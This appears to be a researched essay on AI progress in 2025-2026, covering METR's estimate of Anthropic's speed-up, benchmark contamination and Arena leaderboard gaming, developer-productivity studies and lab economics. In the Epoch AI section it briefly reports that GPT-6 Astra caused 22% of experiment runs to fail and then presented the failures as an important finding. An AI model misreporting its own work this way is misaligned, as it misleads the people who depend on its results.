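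The new records used Epoch AI's revised method, which moved scores by about a point on average, so Fable 5.2 may lie slightly inside or outside that range. One model at the edge of a range is also weak evidence of a faster trend, but the ECI record for 2026 does count against a slowdown.

The sign of an acceleration was weaker when models had to succeed more reliably. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted in spring 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at a 50% success rate, but on trend or slightly below it at 80%.

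Even if the argument about reinforcement learning is right, the predicted slowdown might not happen, because the labs found other ways to improve their models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster in early 2026. AI was also taking over more of the labs' research.

### Anthropic's speed-up in 2026

Claude Mythos, a larger model that Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, started a debate about whether progress was accelerating again. Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on the ECI trend, but on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd thought the faster gain was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggested that it was much bigger, and a lab can't make a jump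 like that every few months.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

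The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the speed-up isn't real. Or Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

A one-off jump could also explain some of the apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted quite well. On that reading, progress did speed up, but by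 less than METR's main figure.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but less of the initial rise in late 2025. Outsiders can't check these claims properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

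If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Capability grows through both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where the two matter equally, a threefold speed-up in methods requires nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty in both steps, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times as much labour. She settles on about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

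Anthropic's staff informally estimated the figure at twelve, which seems to support her. But staff estimates had looked inflated before. In the spring they reported that Mythos made them four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated about 1.6 times.

The same reasoning implies that the speed-up will be hard to sustain unless AI's contribution keeps growing, because each improvement takes more work than the last. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

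## Do higher scores mean more useful models?

Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (April 2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. Labs therefore wanted higher scores whether or not their models were becoming more useful. Benchmark scores rose quickly, but the small gains between releases may have come partly from labs getting better at tests. This is hard to rule out for a gain of two ECI points. Studies of people using AI at work provide a separate check on the much larger change over two years.

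### How a score can rise without a better model

Many benchmark questions, and sometimes their answers, are on the web, where labs gather training text. A model trained on this text may reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. This is called contamination, and it can be unintentional. For example, some models appeared to have memorized answers to SWE-bench Verified.

A lab can also train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, without using the actual questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The student learns something, but their score can improve more than their general ability.

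Scores also depend on the test settings. Reiter (2025) says that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that Reiter thought might be defensible, but the change made comparison with other models meaningless. Labs can also let a model work for longer than most customers would wait, so its score may not reflect the results those customers get. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task to get its record score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

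Some benchmarks are also badly made. In an October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and could not get enough information to judge the other four.

### Llama 4 on the Arena

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417, which the announcement, reproduced by Willison, attributed to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed it was the model they could download. The downloadable model ranked 32nd once the Arena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

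The Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Llama 4. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

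The experimental version's rating correctly reflected voters' preference for its answers, but it was misleading because Meta released a different model. On the ECI, the released Maverick scores almost 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Private testing

Later that month, researchers at several universities and the language model developer Cohere published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied about 2 million battles, as the Arena calls its paired comparisons, from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 to find out which companies were testing unreleased models there under anonymous names.

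"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta on the Arena between January and March 2025, along with 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The paper found none from academic labs. A company did not have to publish the ratings of variants it decided not to release, so it could test many and release the one voters liked best.

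The team suspected this was one reason the top place changed hands so quickly. An experimental Gemini model took the lead on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini took it back the next day. Google could hardly have developed a new model in that week, so it was probably testing several at once. On the ECI, that month's GPT-4o was only 0.3 points better than the August version, and more than six points below September's o1-preview. Sceptics can cite it as a new leader that was barely more capable than the model before it, though users may simply have liked its writing.

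The Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles. The highest daily share for a single model was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka. Companies that serve their own models can collect users' requests, so more battles gave them more data. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

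The Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because users' requests change. Non-English requests rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and a model retired before then keeps a rating based on the older mix. In the team's simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

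### What a lab gains by choosing the best variant

Suppose a lab has several equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1200. Votes are a limited sample, so each measured rating will be a little too high or too low. If the lab publishes only the highest rating, that rating will usually be too high. The table shows the average result for random errors of 6 points, roughly what one would expect after 3,000 votes, and 11 points, about the error in the Cohere team's own test.

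| Equally good variants tested | Best rating, typical error 6 points | Best rating, typical error 11 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1203 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1209 | 1217 |
| 27 | 1212 | 1222 |
| 50 | 1213 | 1225 |

The Cohere team submitted the same model to the Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which it considered good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

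LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two identical copies' error margins overlapped, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A lab gains from choosing the highest score because identical models can get different scores.

LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the paper's team chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 13 in the table. The gain also shrinks as people vote on the released model. If the votes from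 private testing still count, another 3,000 votes will halve it.

An 11-point gain can move a model up several places, but users would prefer it to a model rated 11 points lower only about 52 times in 100. Luck on this scale probably can't explain Llama 4's fall from second place to 32nd, since the first and tenth models were 63 points apart in the mid-2025 example from *Arena-Rank*. Meta's experimental version was better at pleasing voters than the version it released.

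When variants really differ, choosing the best one is a normal part of developing a model, and LMArena argues that it is good to help labs do this. But the variant that Arena voters like best may not be the best model. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there, whether or not the model is better.

LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said it had published its rules on private testing in March 2024, that any developer could use private testing, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It said it showed the best models more often to make the site better for users. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison wanted the Arena to go further and publish how many variants each company had tested and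 how they had scored. He was disappointed that its first replies had not addressed companies choosing their best result. Cohere has an interest in the dispute too, because its models compete on the site.

### Training on the Arena's requests

Arena users often repeat requests, which makes it easier to train a model for the Arena. The Cohere team found that 7.3% of the requests it received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Training for the Arena should otherwise be harder than training for a fixed exam, because users can ask anything.

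To measure how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps but with different shares of Arena data. It then compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---:|---:|---:|
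| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the academic exam, fell slightly. The team concluded that the gains were specific to the Arena. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by an AI, so the result did not show that a model could gain as much with human voters. The team had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely matched the Arena's, but the match might be weaker for models trained on data so similar to the test.

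The MMLU scores also don't show whether the model became more useful. Practice on real users' requests may make it a better assistant without teaching it more law or chemistry. But the experiment shows that a lab can greatly improve one score in a short training run without improving another. A small gain on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

### Programmers with and without AI

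METR tested usefulness more directly between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had believed AI made them 20% faster, according to Dubach.

By early 2025, models scored far above GPT-4 on programming benchmarks, so this result was strong evidence that benchmark gains did not always help people with their work. The result applies to developers who knew their projects well, and it doesn't show that AI slowed beginners or people writing something new.

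METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was hard for them to say how long a task had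 taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. If developers tended to withhold such tasks from the experiment, the true average speedup would be higher.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up. The experiment could not establish the size of the speedup, or how much of the change came from better models rather than more practice with the tools. The developers were reluctant to work without AI, even for pay, which is evidence that they had come to find it useful.

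Their own estimates of the benefit are less reliable. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR had measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, though in a different group.

### More code and more finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

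AI probably caused only part of this increase. The main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%, based on comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but part of that difference may be because the most productive developers chose to use AI more.

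The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed stayed about the same. But humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment.

He and colleagues also tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They found no clear extra gain after any of the three releases, even though reviewers had praised both Opus models as large advances in coding. The test could easily have missed a gain, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. It also could not detect benefits that reached everyone at once.

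Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Unlike He and colleagues, they found the gains followed the timing of major model launches. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes a programmer's lines, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

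| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

AI greatly increased the amount of code, but people still had to review it, combine it with other work and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what that means, suppose that code and human review matter equally at one stage of production, and that both start at 1. Then

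output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. A company could then switch to a much better coding model and release little more software until it found a faster way to review the code.

This is also a reason to be careful with figures on how much code AI produces. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. On GitHub, lines of code rose 17-fold, but releases rose only 30%.

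Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more.

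### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. In October 2026 the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failing result, because someone has to find and fix every mistake.

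The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart.

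The November test included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had nearly the same ECI score. A customer comparing only their ECI scores would have missed this difference. The test had only 11 tasks from one organisation, so the difference could be smaller or reversed elsewhere.

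Anthropic's best result also rose from 65% to 82% with one release, if the October and November scores are comparable. Epoch AI had already dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Until a model reaches that standard, each improvement reduces the number of corrections, but a person still has to check everything. Once it does, the organisation can hand the task over to the model. The practical benefit can therefore come suddenly even if scores have been rising steadily.

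### Why a single release can be hard to notice

On the Arena, a large improvement can consist of steps that few people would notice. The average model gained about 220 rating points from May 2023 to August 2024, enough to score 78% against the average model of May 2023. If labs had delivered that gain in ten equal releases, each would have added 22 points, and users would have preferred each release to the previous one about 53 times in 100. Someone comparing two successive releases would need roughly a thousand votes to be confident that the newer one was better.

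How much a newer model helps also depends on what people use it for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) advises that Claude Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage is in difficult, complex or long tasks. People who already get good answers have little to gain from the newer model.

Progress also differs by field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points lower on software engineering. A programmer who switched from Claude Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra might have seen no improvement.

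Some releases do stand out. In September 2026, Jozefiak wrote in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were the three models from the previous twelve months that had made him "stop and say whoa". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had launched 18 models between January and mid-August alone. Jozefiak is only one enthusiastic user, but records from the company that He and colleagues studied also show a large change over a longer period. Its developers labelled almost none of their pull requests as written by AI at the start of 2024, and about 90% by April 2026.

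## What each improvement cost and whether models earned it back

Labs pay once to train a model and again each time it answers a question. Reinforcement learning added little to training costs in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to a better method rather than a large increase in training compute. But reasoning models trained this way write much longer answers, so they cost more to run. To make a profit, a lab had to earn back both costs before customers switched to a better model.

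### Why reinforcement learning looked cheap

Labs rarely publish what they spend on reinforcement learning. Among leading models, DeepSeek's R1 is the main exception, because the company described its training in some detail. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model. Epoch AI also notes that leading labs often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining a single model.

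Some reasoning models needed even less. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1, but its reinforcement learning used less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. Neither figure is a good guide to how much compute o1 or o3 needed, because Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on worked answers from other companies' reasoning models.

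In January 2025 Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions or billions. OpenAI had already used ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's, and it released o3 four months after o1. At that pace, compute for reinforcement learning would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI predicted that reinforcement learning compute would catch up with that of the largest training runs by about 2026 and then grow only as fast.

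The table shows why the first increases were easy to afford. It starts from Epoch AI's round numbers of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, and treats all post-training as reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Compared with the row above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 million | $202 million | – |
| $20 million | $220 million | 1.1 times |
| $200 million | $400 million | 1.8 times |
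| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 5.5 times |
| $20 billion | $20.2 billion | 9.2 times |

A lab can increase its reinforcement learning a hundredfold before the total bill even doubles.

These figures leave out the research behind each run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or answering users. Reinforcement learning also needs many hard problems with answers a computer can check, and developers may not be able to get enough of them just by spending more money.

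### What a tenfold increase bought

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of using more compute on a reasoning model: training it for longer with reinforcement learning, or letting it think for longer about each answer. It uses OpenAI's published charts of o1's scores on AIME, a school mathematics contest. Using 100 times as much compute on each answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

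Each tenfold increase in thinking raised scores by about 30 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised them by about half that. To get from 20% to 80% by training alone, OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Its chart for o3 fits this estimate, as scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ten times as much reinforcement learning raised scores about as much as tripling the length of the answers. Later models followed the same pattern. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. The second comparison fits Ord's rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

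Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining compute, which had grown about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT generation. Older research suggested that a model would need to do about 1,000 times as much thinking per answer to match one such step. By Ord's rule, achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in the compute used for it. He estimated in November 2025 that labs had already increased this compute a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. For another millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of the same size.

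The millionfold estimate is shaky because part of the older research used board games. Even the comparison between training and thinking depends mostly on one mathematics contest and one company's charts. It also assumes a fixed training method, although labs could get more from the same compute with better problems or algorithms. Ord thought pretraining had stalled, leaving longer answers as the main way to turn more compute into better results. He was wrong about pretraining, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster a few months later, but he was right that labs could not repeat the almost free increases of 2024 and 2025.

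Reinforcement learning can be worth its cost even when it is expensive, because a well-trained model needs fewer tokens. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion running its models in 2025. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning let every answer use a third as many tokens, OpenAI would save nearly $6 billion a year. That would easily cover the step from $200 million to $2 billion in the table, but not the next step, to $20 billion. The real saving would be smaller, because many ChatGPT answers involve little reasoning.

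### Longer answers and cheaper tokens

To show what longer answers cost, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with its likely starting point, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same answer length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only somewhat better. Most of its improvement came from making good use of answers about 30 times as long. Ord suggests that the first reasoning models cost roughly 1% more to train than their base models, but that labs or their customers had to pay about 30 times as much per answer to get the best results.

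Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the fall varied widely between tasks. A customer's bill could still rise if the model wrote more tokens. If tokens cost a tenth as much but the model writes 30 times as many, each answer costs three times as much.

List prices can be misleading. GPT-4.1 roughly matched GPT-4.5 at about 95% less per token, but this doesn't show that the price of that level of capability fell by 95%, because o3-mini, which was older than both, scored higher and cost even less per token. o3-mini also uses extra tokens to reason before it answers, so a customer would have had to try all three models on a real task to find out which was cheapest.

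Falling prices limit how long a lab can charge a premium. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. A lab that needs two years to recover what it spent on a new ability will spend the second year competing with models that people can run themselves.

Prices were still falling in late 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new versions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was about 3% of the revenue the company would otherwise have had, and its revenue still grew by more than $5 billion. The price of a fixed level of capability can fall quickly while the average customer pays nearly as much as before, because people move to better models or use them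 more.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported in March 2026 that companies' total AI spending was rising even as token prices fell. It also predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would raise prices to look profitable before going public. This had not happened by November. OpenAI had instead made "aggressive price cuts", which helped its growth recover, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

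### The argument that each model pays for itself

A lab can lose more money every year even if all its models are profitable. Amodei explained how on a podcast in August 2025 (Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*). In his simplified example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it also spends $10 billion training a third model.

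| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | – | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Every finished model has earned twice its training cost, but the company's loss keeps growing because each new model costs ten times as much as the last. If the company stopped training new models, it would make money until customers left.

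The example leaves out most of the cost of running the models. If each model earns twice its training cost, the company needs a gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying for the computation that answers users) of at least 50% to break even on it. The example also counts only each model's own training run and ignores experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Each model must also earn its money within a year. Even if all this happens, the first model's $200 million pays for only a fifth of the second, so the company depends on investors until costs grow more slowly.

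Altman made a narrower claim that month. "We're profitable on inference," he said in Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." This claim compares revenue only with the cost of inference, which means running trained models, so it could be true even if no OpenAI model ever earned back its training cost. Search Engine Journal reports that he later said OpenAI would be profitable much sooner if it weren't increasing its training budget so aggressively.

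### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI, tested these claims on GPT-5. They used press reports, statements by OpenAI and some informed guesses, and revised their figures in March 2026 after people familiar with the matter sent corrections. (Epoch AI has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but says neither company reviewed the study.)

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-5 earned on its own. The study therefore covers everything OpenAI sold between GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December, including older models. OpenAI's revenue passed $1 billion a month in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December, which suggests an average of about $1.5 billion a month.

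| August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---:|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Running the models | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

After paying for computation, OpenAI had about $2 billion left. Its gross margin was an estimated 30%, with a 90% range from 25% to 45%, compared with the 60% to 80% more typical of software companies. Other costs used up the $2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research. The split of staff costs is particularly uncertain, because Sevilla and colleagues had to guess that 40% of staff pay went to running products. They also left out a deal under which Microsoft reportedly received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or another $1.2 billion.

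Altman was right that OpenAI earned more than it spent on computation for users, but "very profitable" was an exaggeration, partly because OpenAI gives so much of that computation away. In 2025 it spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying customers and roughly as much on inference for free users. Counting only paying customers, its gross margin that year was about 66%. Serving free users does bring in some revenue, since some subscribe later and OpenAI has since begun showing many of them advertisements.

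Research cost much more. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on it in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff and $1 billion on data. They charged about $5 billion of this to GPT-5, a deliberately low figure that covers only what OpenAI spent between releasing o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5's $2 billion of gross profit covered less than half of that. Even at the 66% margin on paying customers, gross profit over four months would have been only about $4 billion.

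### How long GPT-5 would have had to last

With revenue of $1.5 billion a month and a gross margin of one third, OpenAI earned $0.5 billion a month after running costs, so it would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion. The table shows how this time changes with the margin, revenue growth, and the share of research costs assigned to GPT-5 rather than to later models. The growth columns assume that revenue triples each year, as OpenAI's was doing. With or without growth, revenue over the first four months matches the actual $6 billion.

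| Gross margin | All research, level revenue | All research, growing revenue | Half the research, level revenue | Half the research, growing revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 13.3 months | 9.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 33% | 10.0 months | 8.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 45% | 7.4 months | 6.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

GPT-5 lasted about four months before GPT-5.2 replaced it. It would have paid for itself only if its margin was at the top of the plausible range and half of its research cost was charged to later models. Faster growth helps less than one might expect, because most of the extra revenue arrives after the model has been replaced.

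Some of GPT-5's research cost could reasonably be charged to later models, because the experiments taught OpenAI things it could use in GPT-5.2 and GPT-6. But GPT-5 also benefited from earlier work, such as the reasoning methods behind o1 and o3, and the halved figures in the table don't include the cost of that work. Suppose every model passes on half of its research cost to the next one, and research spending grows 2.3-fold a year, the rate Sevilla and colleagues use. GPT-5 would then pass on $2.5 billion and inherit about $1.9 billion from the previous four months. Its bill would fall only from $5 billion to $4.4 billion, and it would still need almost nine months to break even.

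One can also count GPT-5's successors as part of the same investment. GPT-5.2 earned about $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, which brought the total since August to about $4 billion. But Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had by then spent over $7 billion developing the series. They thought another three months might be enough to close the gap. At February's rate of about $0.7 billion a month, closing it would take a little over four months, so the series would break even about eleven months after GPT-5's launch.

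This gives labs a financial reason to release many small improvements. A new base model is expensive, and a lab that sells it unchanged may have only a few months before a rival releases a better one. A lab that adds cheap post-training every month or two, as DeepSeek did with V3, can keep earning from the same base for a year. Each improvement only has to be large enough to keep customers from leaving.

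Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, based on the S-1, the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before its stock market listing. A Claude model therefore seems to earn most of its money within six months, which is too short a period for a model that needs ten months to break even. Anthropic's growth exaggerates the effect, though, because its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and new customers usually start with new models.

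Many customers who gave up an old Claude model must have moved to a newer one, so Anthropic kept their business. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a company earns back its research costs than whether a single model does. Sevilla and colleagues make a similar point about investors, who will accept losses on current models if they expect the company to profit later. Uber, for example, lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023.

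### What the companies' accounts showed in late 2026

Anthropic was close to covering all its costs in 2026, including the training of future models. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter, $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the loss included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts.

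According to the analysis firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. This spending includes more than the cost of serving customers. In Amodei's example, the company always spends five times as much on training as it earns. Anthropic avoided that pattern because its revenue grew about as fast as its costs. Its third-quarter sales were about twelve times those of a year earlier.

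Anthropic had also used up little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If those figures are comparable, all its models and research up to then had cost only about $10 billion more than customers had paid.

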